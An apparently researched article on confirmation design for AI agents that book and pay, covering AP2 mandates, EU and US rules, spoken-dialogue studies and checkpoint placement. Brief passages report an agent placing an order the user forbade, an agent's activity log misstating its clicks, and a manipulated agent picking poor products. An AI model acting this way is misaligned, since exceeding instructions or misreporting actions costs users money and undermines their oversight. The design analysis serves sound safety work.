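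### AP2: signed mandates for present and absent users

AP2 records the user's consent to a purchase in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the user approved. A payment mandate gives the payment companies the amount, the payee and the card or account to charge.

When the user is present, the shop first signs a checkout that lists the items and the total. The documentation's example, for a pair of shoes, also includes the return policy. The agent passes this checkout to the trusted surface, which displays it and asks the user to approve, for instance with a fingerprint. The surface then signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout, and the shop must compare that hash with the hash of its latest version before completing the sale. If the fare has risen to €436 since the user approved €420, the hashes differ and the shop can't use the old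 approval.

When shops use AP2 through UCP, the app must also verify the shop's signature before showing the user the checkout, and the shop must refuse any order without a mandate.

AP2 has "open" mandates for users who will be away, which state limits instead of a finished purchase. One example in the documentation is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The agent must first repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the user must approve that description and authenticate. When the agent later finds a purchase within the limits, it signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. The shop and payment companies receive both mandates and check one against the other.

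The limits can cover acceptable products, shops and payment methods, a price range, a total budget, a date range and how often the agent may buy. If a company doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must treat the check as failed, and it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase directly. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. In its sample, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 within one hour, and the agent buys shoes for $199.

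For the flight request, a user who was going out could approve "Norda to Rome on Saturday, up to €450, until six this evening". AP2's standard limits cover the price and the airline, but not refund terms or a condition such as "leaving before noon". Developers can define other types of limit, and for the departure time the agent could list the flights that qualify. If nobody turns the user's condition into a limit the airline can check, the condition exists only in the conversation, and the agent can break it without invalidating the mandate.

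Limits also don't make the agent choose well. AP2's documentation acknowledges that a manipulated agent may pick a poor product, and says that the limits cap the worst loss. A €449 ticket with a hopeless connection could satisfy a €450 limit. The question put to users before they leave therefore has to mention the conditions they would care about when they return, as well as the maximum price.

AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. Under that definition, a developer who entered 450 for a €450 flight would set a limit of €4.50. The trusted surface should show the stored limit in euros, such as "€450.00", before the user approves it.

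The two protocols cover the six steps unevenly:

| Step | CHEQ | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Airline signs the operation and its values | Shop signs the checkout |
| Show | Confirmation server displays them | Trusted surface displays them |
| Record | Confirmation server adds a signature | Trusted surface signs two mandates |
| Expire | No expiry in the example | Optional, recommended for open mandates |
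| Execute once | Required, but with no method | Agent waits for a rejection before using an open mandate again |
| Ask again | No method | Changed checkout no longer matches |

Neither AP2 nor CHEQ handles the whole flight request. AP2's standard mandates cover checkouts and payments, so the Friday cancellation needs a separate approval or a new type of mandate. CHEQ is meant to support workflows of several actions, but its only example contains one action. For now, a developer would have to build the combined approval in the agent's own program.

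AP2 is further along than CHEQ but is still changing. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that Google was giving AP2 to the alliance, an industry group that sets open standards, and releasing version 0.2, which adds support for absent users. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the alliance's announcement to 28 April 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group will review and further develop AP2 and a related Mastercard framework. Developers may also see "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" in earlier AP2 documentation; version 0.2 replaced these with open and closed mandates.

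### European rules: amount, payee and the order button

European payment law already requires a similar link between an approval and a transaction. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks and other payment providers must apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments, which usually means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 adds what AP2's glossary calls "dynamic linking". The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee and create an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

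The bank's approval screen protects the user against a fare that rises from €420 to €436 or a payment to a stranger, but not against a booking for the wrong week, since €420 to Norda is the same payment on 10 and 17 October. A designer therefore can't rely on that screen to confirm the flight. Payment providers may also skip strong authentication for some payments, including many online payments of up to €30, so an agent might add a €30 bag without the bank asking the user to approve it.

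These rules work less well when the user is absent, because Article 5 ties approval to a specific amount and payee. For some card payments, the payer can approve an exact sum for the provider to block before the final price is known, which resembles a spending limit. But an instruction to buy from whichever airline is cheapest also leaves the payee undecided.

A second European rule, Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (Directive 2011/83/EU), requires an online seller to state a product's main characteristics and total price clearly, directly before the consumer orders. The consumer must explicitly acknowledge that the order creates an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the seller must label it "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer.

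The directive exempts passenger transport from most of its rules, including the right to withdraw within 14 days, but not from this one. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, whatever the rest of the page makes clear.

When an agent presses Norda's button, the traveller may never see its label. The directive doesn't specify whether the agent's click counts as the consumer's own acknowledgement. A designer can put the same message on the agent's button, which is one reason the good screen question above uses "Pay €420 and switch flights" instead of "Continue".

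### American rules: correcting errors and disputing payments

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, gives sellers a reason to offer a confirmation step. Section 10 lets a person escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a broad term that includes an ordinary ordering website, if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The official comment gives a confirmation screen as an example of such an opportunity. The person must also promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from what they received.

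If a traveller typed the wrong date into Norda's website and had no chance to check it, section 10 could help. If the traveller's own agent entered the wrong date, a court would have to decide whether the agent's mistake counts, because the section refers to an error made by the individual. The court would also have to decide whether a confirmation page that only the agent saw gave the traveller an opportunity to correct the error.

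Payment law gives the user limited protection. Goodwin explains that under Regulation E, which covers transfers from consumer accounts, a payment is presumed authorised if the user gave an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the user intended. Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably also covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute purchases they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the seller usually bears the loss.

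### Who is responsible when the agent presses the button

Goodwin considers the legal position fairly clear between users and their banks, but not between users and the company that provides the agent. Courts would have to decide each case from what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin advises providers that a voice prompt or checkbox is not enough, and that the record should show what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. For the spoken flight question, the provider should therefore keep the exact words the agent read out as well as the caller's yes.

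*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) shows how accurate records can fail to settle a dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent places an order. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the payment service's show a charge, and the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy. Nothing connects the charge to that instruction. Luitel proposes a task number that appears in every company's records and points to a signed statement of what the user allowed. AP2 supplies some of this evidence, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their records.

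The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would address part of the problem. Luitel reports that the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one authorised to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and that it would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. But it would not expressly require records that link the user's request to the final outcome across different companies.

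The act was still a bill when Luitel described it on 24 August 2026, and it imposes no duties unless Congress passes it. The institute's work would not yet help with the flight request either, because its draft plan of February 2026 starts with agents that operate inside organisations and leaves agents that deal with outside companies for later.

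## Interpreting the reply and handling corrections

If the user answers the final question with a plain "yes", the program can send the two calls it froze. But the user may instead type "yes, but the afternoon one", "ok", a question about luggage, or nothing. The program then has to decide whether the reply permits a €420 payment. Researchers working on telephone dialogue systems had the same problem, because callers often answered yes-or-no questions with something else.

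### Replies to right and wrong questions

*Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) analysed 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. One system mostly used implicit confirmation and the other used only explicit confirmation. Twenty people made three enquiries with each. The researchers paired every confirmation question with the caller's reply, and counted a question as wrong if it contained a recognition error or a mistaken assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel today.

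| | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| Reply contained a yes | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply contained a no | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Reply contained neither | 7.1% | 37.1% | 100% | 84.6% |
| Reply corrected a value | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Average words in the reply | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

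Words such as "right" and "wrong" counted as a yes or a no. The percentages appear to leave out nine turns in which the caller said nothing.

Callers gave the longest replies to wrong implicit questions, since they had to object to something the question took for granted. They often changed their word order to do this ("To Amsterdam I want to travel"), in 26.9 per cent of replies to wrong implicit questions compared with 1.2 per cent of replies to right ones.

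### Waiting for a yes or watching for a no

The percentages for wrong explicit questions correspond to 113 spoken replies, of which 64 contained a no, 7 a yes and 42 neither. A system that went ahead unless it received a no would have acted on 49 of the 113 errors, while one that required a yes would have acted on 7. The second system would also have held back after 15 of the 211 right questions, when callers confirmed in some other way, such as by repeating the value.

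Krahmer and colleagues express this as precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of errors that raise an alarm. For the absence of a yes:

precision = 106 / (106 + 15) = 88%

recall = 106 / 113 = 94%

The presence of a "no" has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of only 57 per cent. The 1999 paper gives these figures in its text but swaps them in its table. The counts support the text, as does the journal version, *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001).

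For an agent that gets 2 per cent of €420 bookings wrong, going ahead unless the user says no would cost an average of €3.64 per booking in wrong tickets, while waiting for a yes would cost €0.52. This assumes that users notice every error and reply as the Dutch callers did. Extra questions to users who confirmed in some other way would cost about €0.08 each, adding less than a cent per booking to the cost of waiting for a yes.

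A reply can contain both a yes and a correction. Krahmer and colleagues suggest that the seven callers who said yes to a wrong question were accepting the part that was right. Their example is a caller who is asked about Amsterdam Central Station and replies, "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". A program should therefore check for both. In the 2001 paper, a learning program used hand-labelled features of the replies to predict whether the preceding question was wrong. It was right 83 per cent of the time using only whether the reply contained a yes, 90 per cent using only the number of values the caller corrected, and 96 per cent using both. Always guessing that the question was right would have scored 68 per cent.

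Bohus repeated the count for RoomLine, the conference-room system, and found a similar pattern in a larger set of replies. When the system explicitly confirmed a right value, 94 per cent of 1,159 replies contained a yes. When the value was wrong, 72 per cent of 279 replies contained a no and 27 per cent contained neither a yes nor a no. In most of those 27 per cent, the caller repeated the right value.

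Krahmer and colleagues excluded another 44 replies from their count, including those in which callers accepted a wrong value by accident or on purpose. The 94 per cent recall therefore overstates how many errors a system would catch by waiting for a yes, which helps only when users notice a mistake and not when they approve without reading.

### Why callers let implicit errors pass

Most of the Dutch callers who heard a wrong implicit confirmation corrected it, but users of the HIGGINS pedestrian guide left 82 per cent of such errors uncorrected. The two results seem to conflict, and RoomLine's result falls between them.

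| System | Wrong implicit confirmations | Not corrected in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch train systems | 29 | 17% |
| RoomLine | 229 | 52% |
| HIGGINS | Not reported | 82% |

The Dutch figure includes three callers who said nothing, rests on only 29 questions, and leaves out the callers who accepted a wrong value. But that exclusion can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 44 excluded replies had followed wrong implicit questions and left the error uncorrected, callers would have failed to correct 49 of 73 errors, or 67 per cent.

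The wording probably explains part of the remaining difference. HIGGINS used short fragments, such as "Ok, a red building", which users easily missed. The Dutch systems put the value into a full question, such as "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", which made no sense if the value was wrong. Skantze points out that some HIGGINS errors were also harmless, because a user who had said something else might still have been able to see a red building.

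RoomLine's callers likewise corrected the errors that affected their task and mostly ignored the rest. Someone who only needed a room on Friday morning, for example, could ignore a mistaken request for a whiteboard. But of the 118 implicit errors that callers did not correct immediately, 61 mattered to the task. Callers corrected 47 of these later in the call and never corrected the other 14. A late correction would not help if a system had already bought a non-refundable ticket.

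RoomLine callers corrected fewer errors when the prompt looked less like a check. They failed to correct 10 per cent of wrong values immediately after an explicit question, 52 per cent after a planned implicit confirmation, and 70 per cent when a value merely appeared in another message. In one example of the last kind, the caller wanted a room on Friday, but the system said it had found three rooms on Monday and asked whether the caller wanted a small or a large one.

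Agents often write messages such as "I found two flights on Saturday the 17th. Morning or afternoon?" If the user answers "morning", that is only weak evidence that they accept the 17th, so the agent still has to state the date in the final question.

### What a yes does to the system's confidence

Most telephone systems set a value's confidence score to 1, or to a label such as "high", when they recognised a yes, and deleted the value when they recognised a no. Bohus objected that the recogniser may have misrecognised the reply, that the reply may contain more than a yes or a no, and that this rule doesn't take into account the value's confidence score before the system asked.

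In his example, a caller asks for a room at 10 a.m., but the system has a confidence of only 0.35 in that time. It asks, "Did you say 10 a.m.?" and the caller replies, "yes until noon". The reply confirms the start time and adds an end time, but the recogniser returns "guest until one" with a confidence of 0.87. A system that looks for the word "yes" won't find it, and may also store the wrong end time.

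Bohus replaced such rules with belief updating, in which a statistical model re-estimates the probability of a value after each reply. The model could use the earlier confidence score, the reply's type, length and pitch, any new value it contained, whether the caller interrupted the system, and how the call had gone so far. It also used a reliability score for each value, based on how often the recogniser had been right when it returned that value. Bohus trained a separate model for each kind of confirmation, because a yes means something different after an explicit question than after an open one.

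The main terms of his model for explicit confirmation are:

*z* = 4.33 − 4.83 × *r* + *a* + *n*

P(value is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *r* is the reliability score. The term *a* is −5.04 if the reply contains a yes, +2.87 if it contains a no and −1.00 if it contains neither. The term *n* is +2.87 if the reply contains a different value for the same slot and 0 otherwise. The model also had a few smaller refinements. For example, it treated the value as almost certainly wrong if the recogniser returned only the word "small", because the recogniser often confused "no" with "small".

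For a value with a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives these probabilities that the value is wrong:

| Recognised reply | No different value in the reply | A different value in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a yes | 1% | 15% |
| Contains neither | 37% | 91% |
| Contains a no | 97% | 99.8% |

A reply that says "yes" but gives a different value is about fifteen times as likely to accompany an error as a plain "yes". A reply with neither "yes" nor "no" leaves considerable doubt, even when it contains no correction.

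Bohus compared his model with RoomLine's hand-written rules. He also used perfect transcripts of the replies to test a simple rule that keeps a value unless the caller says no or gives a different one. The table shows how often the system's belief about a value was still wrong after the reply.

| | Hand-written rules, recogniser output | Simple rule, perfect transcript | Bohus's model, recogniser output |
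|---|---|---|---|
| After explicit confirmation | 16.5% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| After implicit confirmation | 26.1% | 18.3% | 14.0% |

The middle column is the closest to a text-based agent, which also receives the user's exact words. After explicit confirmation, knowing the exact words removed most of the errors. After implicit confirmation, 18.3 per cent of beliefs were still wrong, largely because callers had not objected, and better language understanding can't help when the user makes no correction.

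An earlier paper on the method, *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005), includes a note that the model features were chosen partly using the test data. Bohus and Rudnicky later repeated the procedure correctly on several problems and found little difference.

A separate experiment with new callers gives stronger evidence. Forty non-native speakers of English used RoomLine, half with the hand-written rules and half with belief updating. Callers completed 73.7 per cent of tasks with the rules and 81.3 per cent with belief updating. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it became significant once Bohus adjusted for speech recognition accuracy in each call (p = 0.01). His analysis predicted that belief updating would raise success from 64 to 78 per cent when the recogniser got 30 per cent of words wrong. Successful calls also took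 about 10 per cent fewer turns with belief updating.

An agent's program needs to track the user's permission separately from the probability that the transaction is what the user wanted, though telephone systems could combine the two. A yes gives permission for the transaction shown, and that permission is either present or absent. The probability stays below 1 even after a clear yes, so the agent should still send a receipt that lets the user spot a mistake.

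### When the correction also fails

Recognition errors came in runs, so a caller's correction was especially likely to be misrecognised. Levow found a 44 per cent error rate after a misrecognised utterance. If that rate held after each failure, about one in five callers who were misrecognised would then have two failed corrections in a row.

Several researchers therefore tried to detect corrections from how callers spoke. Bohus reports that a program by Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg was wrong 16 per cent of the time when deciding whether an utterance was a correction. Always guessing the more common class would have been wrong 29 per cent of the time. The same researchers also tried to detect the turn in which a caller first notices an error, which may come before any correction, with an error rate of 12 per cent. Levow found that callers sound different when they correct a misunderstanding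 than when they repeat something the system failed to understand. Her program told the two apart about 75 per cent of the time.

Typed replies have no pitch or volume, but users can still show that they have noticed a possible error before they correct it. If the agent asks about the 17th and the user types "Saturday the 17th?", the user has neither said no nor given a new date. The agent should treat the reply as a sign that the date may be wrong and check it with the user.

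Many systems ask the caller to repeat a reply that makes no sense. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze tested what people do instead. Eight operators guided eight users around a simulated campus in 40 conversations. The operators couldn't hear the users and instead read the output of a speech recogniser that got about 42 per cent of words wrong. Words recognised with low confidence appeared in lighter grey.

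When the operators could not understand an utterance, they were about equally likely to continue with the directions, say that they had not understood, or ask a question about the task, such as "Can you see a restaurant sign?". Only the task questions were followed by significantly fewer failures to understand the user's next utterance. Users also rated their success lower the more often operators said that they had not understood. The number of failures made no difference to these ratings, and most users felt that the operators almost always understood them.

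The operators chose their own reactions, so they may have asked task questions when they already had a good idea of the user's position. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the questions caused the faster recovery. A longer account, *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, gives an example of why a new question can help. An operator asked whether the user had a brick building on the right. The user said "Yes I have", but the recogniser returned "what heard". The operator repeated the question, received "what has", and then asked what else the user could see.

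An agent that can't interpret a reply to the flight question could likewise ask "Do you want the 9.40 or the 15.20?" instead of "Please rephrase that". The agent would then know which flight the user prefers, but would still need the user to agree to the fare. Skantze's operators needed only a good guess about where the user was, but a good guess is not enough to authorise a payment.

A system can also fail by using only part of a correction. In a call that Krahmer and colleagues reproduce, a man repeatedly tells the system that he wants to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system finally asks whether he wants to go from Eindhoven to Zutphen today at 20.00. He replies, "No, I want to travel from Eindhoven to Reuver today at 20.00." Only the destination was wrong, and he corrects it, but the system reacts to the "no" by asking for both stations again.

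### "Ok", conditions and partial answers

A language model would probably handle the Reuver reply easily. It can also interpret "yes, but the afternoon one" far better than a keyword rule such as the one in POLAR's asking variant. None of the telephone studies tested a language model, so the advice that follows extrapolates from their findings. Even a model that interprets every word correctly has to determine what the reply refers to and whether it gives permission.

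"Ok" is often ambiguous, because people also use it to show that they are following. *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus* cites a study by Ward and Heeman in which about half the users of an automated telephone service gave such acknowledgements at least once. In a chat, a user may type "ok" in response to the agent's previous message just as the payment question appears. To avoid mistaking this for approval, the program can record when it displayed the question and ignore any approval sent earlier. It should also have only one question open at a time, so that a yes can't refer to two different things. A button avoids both problems, because it answers only the question it is attached to.

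When a user attaches a condition to a confirmation, the system needs to check whether the pending action meets it. "Yes, if I can take a suitcase" authorises the purchase if the fare includes a suitcase, but leaves unclear whether the user would accept a €30 charge for one. The agent should look up the baggage terms and include them when it asks again. If the user says "Yes, as long as it's the 9.40", the program can compare the condition with the stored booking and proceed if the booking is for the 9.40.

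A user may also accept only part of the action. A user who says "Book it, but keep Friday for now" approves the purchase and rejects the cancellation. It is safer for the agent to ask about the changed plan before booking, although booking straight away would be reasonable since the fare has not changed. The user would have two tickets, and may be expecting a refund for Friday without realizing that it depends on cancelling soon.

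How certain should the program be that a reply is a clear yes? Let *p* be the probability that it is, *L* the loss from an unwanted purchase and *A* the cost of another question. If another question would settle the matter, it is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *A*

If each question costs €0.08, the program should ask again about the €420 ticket when there is more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the user did not mean yes. For a €12 baggage fee, the threshold is about 1 in 144. An "ok" may therefore be enough for the bag but not for the ticket. Nobody can estimate a probability as small as 1 in 5,000 from the wording of a single message, so in practice the program should ask again about the ticket whenever a reply leaves any doubt.

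### Silence

A designer might treat silence as agreement, because people often leave clarification requests unanswered. Purver (2004), cited in the thesis chapter *Higgins evaluation*, found that between 17 and 39 per cent of these requests went unanswered in human conversation. The chapter suggests that some HIGGINS users who ignored a question may have been giving "silent consent".

The HIGGINS data are evidence against treating an ignored question as confirmation. The system asked 94 short questions such as "Red?", 64 about right values and 30 about wrong ones. Users ignored eight of each (12.5 per cent and 26.7 per cent). An ignored question was therefore as likely to be about a wrong value as a right one, although only about a third of all the questions were about wrong values. Silence was also more common after questions about wrong values in the Dutch calls, though there were only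 nine silent turns.

Silence can mean that the question confused the user. In another call from the Dutch study, a caller asks to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the system replies, "What time do you want to travel on July 12?" The caller says nothing, so the system apologises for not understanding and asks the same question again. Krahmer and colleagues argue that it should have confirmed the date explicitly instead.

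If an agent sends a reminder after an unanswered question, it should restate the date, flight and fare, because "Are you still there?" would not help a user who stopped replying over a wrong date.

### From the reply to the next step

Suppose the agent has asked, "Book Saturday's 9.40 for €420, non-refundable, then cancel Friday's 8.15?" The language model can interpret the reply, but the program should control whether the booking and cancellation go ahead. For each reply, the model could output whether the user said yes to this question and a list of anything the reply changes, adds or asks. The program would send the calls only if there is a yes and the list is empty. These two checks are essentially the two features that worked best together in the 2001 study.

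| Reply | Interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", or the button that names the payment | Clear yes | Book Saturday, then cancel Friday |
| "Yes, the 9.40" | Clear yes that repeats a matching value | Book Saturday, then cancel Friday |
| "The 9.40" | Confirms the flight but not the fare | Ask whether to pay the €420 |
| "Yes, but the afternoon one" | Correction | Look up the 15.20 and ask a new question |
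| "Yes, if I can take a suitcase" | Condition | Look up the baggage terms and ask a new question |
| "Book it, but keep Friday for now" | Yes to one part | Ask about the booking alone |
| "Ok" | Agreement or acknowledgement | Ask whether to pay the €420 |
| "Saturday the tenth?" | Doubt about the date | Check the date with the user, then ask again |
| "No" | Refusal for an unknown reason | Change nothing and ask what is wrong |
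| No reply | No permission | Change nothing, send one reminder and let the hold lapse |

A correction to one detail often changes others. A user who asked for "the afternoon one" has chosen the 15.20 flight without knowing that it costs €455. The agent therefore has to ask a complete new question: "The 15.20 on Saturday costs €455, also non-refundable. Shall I book it and then cancel Friday's 8.15?"

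A bare "no" doesn't tell the agent what is wrong, since the user may object to the fare, the time or the loss of the Friday flight. A few HIGGINS users rejected correct values, possibly because the question made them doubt their own description. The agent should leave the Friday booking unchanged and ask an open question such as "What would you like to change?", because guessing the reason could lead to several more wrong proposals.

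If the user corrects the agent twice, a third question of the same kind may fail too. An agent that has misread the airline's page may misread it again when it looks up the correction. The agent can instead show the Saturday flights with their times and fares and let the user pick one. It then only has to ask the user to confirm the price and the cancellation.

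## Placing confirmations in a task of many steps

A caller gave a telephone system perhaps six values, and the system then made one booking. An agent that changes a flight on the airline's website may take thirty steps before it reaches the payment page, including logging in, opening the calendar, picking a date, choosing a flight, filling in the passenger's details and declining several extras. A confirmation question at the payment page can keep the user from spending €420 by mistake, but it comes too late to prevent wasted work if an earlier step was wrong.

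Suppose the agent clicks 17 October instead of 10 October at the fifth step. Every later step then prepares a booking for the wrong week. When the user spots the date in the final question and says no, the agent has to redo 26 steps. Even an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 30 steps without an error only 55 per cent of the time. Asking at every step is no better, because at 15 seconds a question the user would spend seven and a half minutes answering, about as long as it takes to change the flight without an agent.

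### How people recover from an agent's mistake

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a schedule between these extremes. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing *Overcooked*, a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others.

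Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time. Checking everything didn't appeal either, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

When something went wrong, people usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screen with what they had asked for.
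2. **Diagnose.** If it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated everything from that step onwards.

All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 reached the second and 33 reached the third. In five trials, participants missed an error. Some *Overcooked* players noticed an odd result but expected the agent to correct it later because the agent kept going.

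One of the most frequent errors was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and its actions. In the travel task, the list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A checkpoint that displays only the agent's account would hide this error, so the checkpoint should show the page or the stored values, as the final question does.

### A model for placing checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. If every step takes equally long, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

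T(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + V(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. "Confirm" is the time for one checkpoint, "diagnose" the time to inspect one step, "correct" the time to explain the fix, and "redo" the time the agent needs to repeat one step. V(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onwards if the system chooses the best checkpoints. It is zero after the last step. The probabilities come from the agent's chance of getting each step right. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

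In a hypothetical task of four steps, the agent picks a date, picks a flight, enters the passenger's details and adds a bag. It gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing takes 3 seconds a step and redoing takes 20 seconds a step. The comparison can leave out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, because they are the same for every schedule.

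If the user checks after every step, the expected time *T* for one step is:

*T* = 10 + 0.2 × (3 + 20 + *T*)

The *T* on the right is there because the agent may also get the repeated step wrong. Solving gives 18.25 seconds, or 73 seconds for four steps. If the user checks after every second step, the time for each pair is:

*T* = 10 + 0.2 × (3 + 40 + *T*) + 0.16 × (6 + 20 + 18.25)

The second term covers an error in the first step, after which the agent redoes both steps. The third covers an error in the second step only, which leaves one step to verify in the time already calculated. Each pair takes 32.1 seconds, and both pairs together take about 64. The same method gives the other values in this table.

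| When the user checks | Each step 80% reliable | Each step 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 73 s | 47 s |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 64 s | 29 s |
| Only at the end | 76 s | 24 s |

The halfway check is worth interrupting the user at 80 per cent reliability, but not at 95 per cent. In a 16-step task that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the model placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when reliability was 70 per cent or lower, and only one, at the end, when it was 99 per cent. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the checkpoints clustered there. The checkpoints were further apart when confirming took longer, or when diagnosing errors or redoing steps was quicker.

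In simulations with 5,000 runs for each setting, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checkpoints. So when all steps are about equally reliable, a designer can get most of the benefit by choosing roughly the right number of checkpoints, without solving the formula.

### The trial with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model by having 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played *Overcooked*. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with an assumed reliability of 87.5, 91 and 93 per cent per step. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same point.

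| | Time with checkpoints, compared with a check at the end |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.54% (229 s instead of 265 s) |
| Shopping | −17.44% |
| Image editing | −7.46% |
| *Overcooked* | −15.64% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most of the time saved came from redoing fewer steps. Each confirmation was also 38 per cent quicker, because people only had to review the latest steps.

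The 13.54 per cent saving applies when the agent makes a mistake. Each participant had only one extra trial without an error, and checkpoints can only add time to such a run. At the assumed reliability, about a third of runs would contain no error, so the average saving would be smaller. The reliability figures also came from 2025 agents, and a more reliable agent needs fewer checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues did not test evenly spaced checkpoints or a check after every step with participants, so the trial shows that some intermediate checks are better than none, but not that the formula's schedule is better than a simpler one.

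The finding about early errors is the most useful one for the flight request. A wrong date or the wrong choice between two Friday bookings makes every later step wrong, and the agent can check both within its first few steps. One short question at that point ("Saturday 10 October, the 9.40?") may prevent more wasted work than several checks spread through the passenger form.

### Why a payment needs its own question

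The model minimises time on the assumption that the agent can redo any step, which is not true of a non-refundable payment. If the user's time is valued at €20 an hour, as in the break-even rule, the €420 loss is equivalent to 21 hours. In the model, a wrong payment adds only 20 seconds of repeated work.

Setting the time to redo the payment step to 21 hours would not be enough to protect the payment, because in the model the user inspects a step after the agent has carried it out. A checkpoint just before the payment catches earlier errors but doesn't show the payment itself, and one just after it comes too late. The final confirmation has to show the pending call before it runs, wherever the other checkpoints fall. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

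The model also has no term for errors the user overlooks. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the estimate of the agent's reliability as it works, raising it after each successful step. If the estimate starts from nine successes and one failure, ten more successes raise it from 90 to 95 per cent, and the checkpoints move further apart. But if the system treats an approval as a success, a user who approves without looking also raises the estimate. The agent would then ask for confirmation less often even if it had become no more reliable.

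### What repetition does to attention

People pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated, which security researchers call habituation. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, had people answer the same pop-up many times, then changed some of its text and recorded who noticed. Their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), added groups who had seen the pop-up only a few times. With an ordinary pop-up, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third.

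Habituation also spreads from one kind of prompt to another. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification were less attentive to a security warning they saw only once, and less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and fatigue did not explain it. Users could therefore be less attentive to even their first payment question if it looks like an agent's routine "May I open this page?"

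The closest evidence for agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of one for a routine command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

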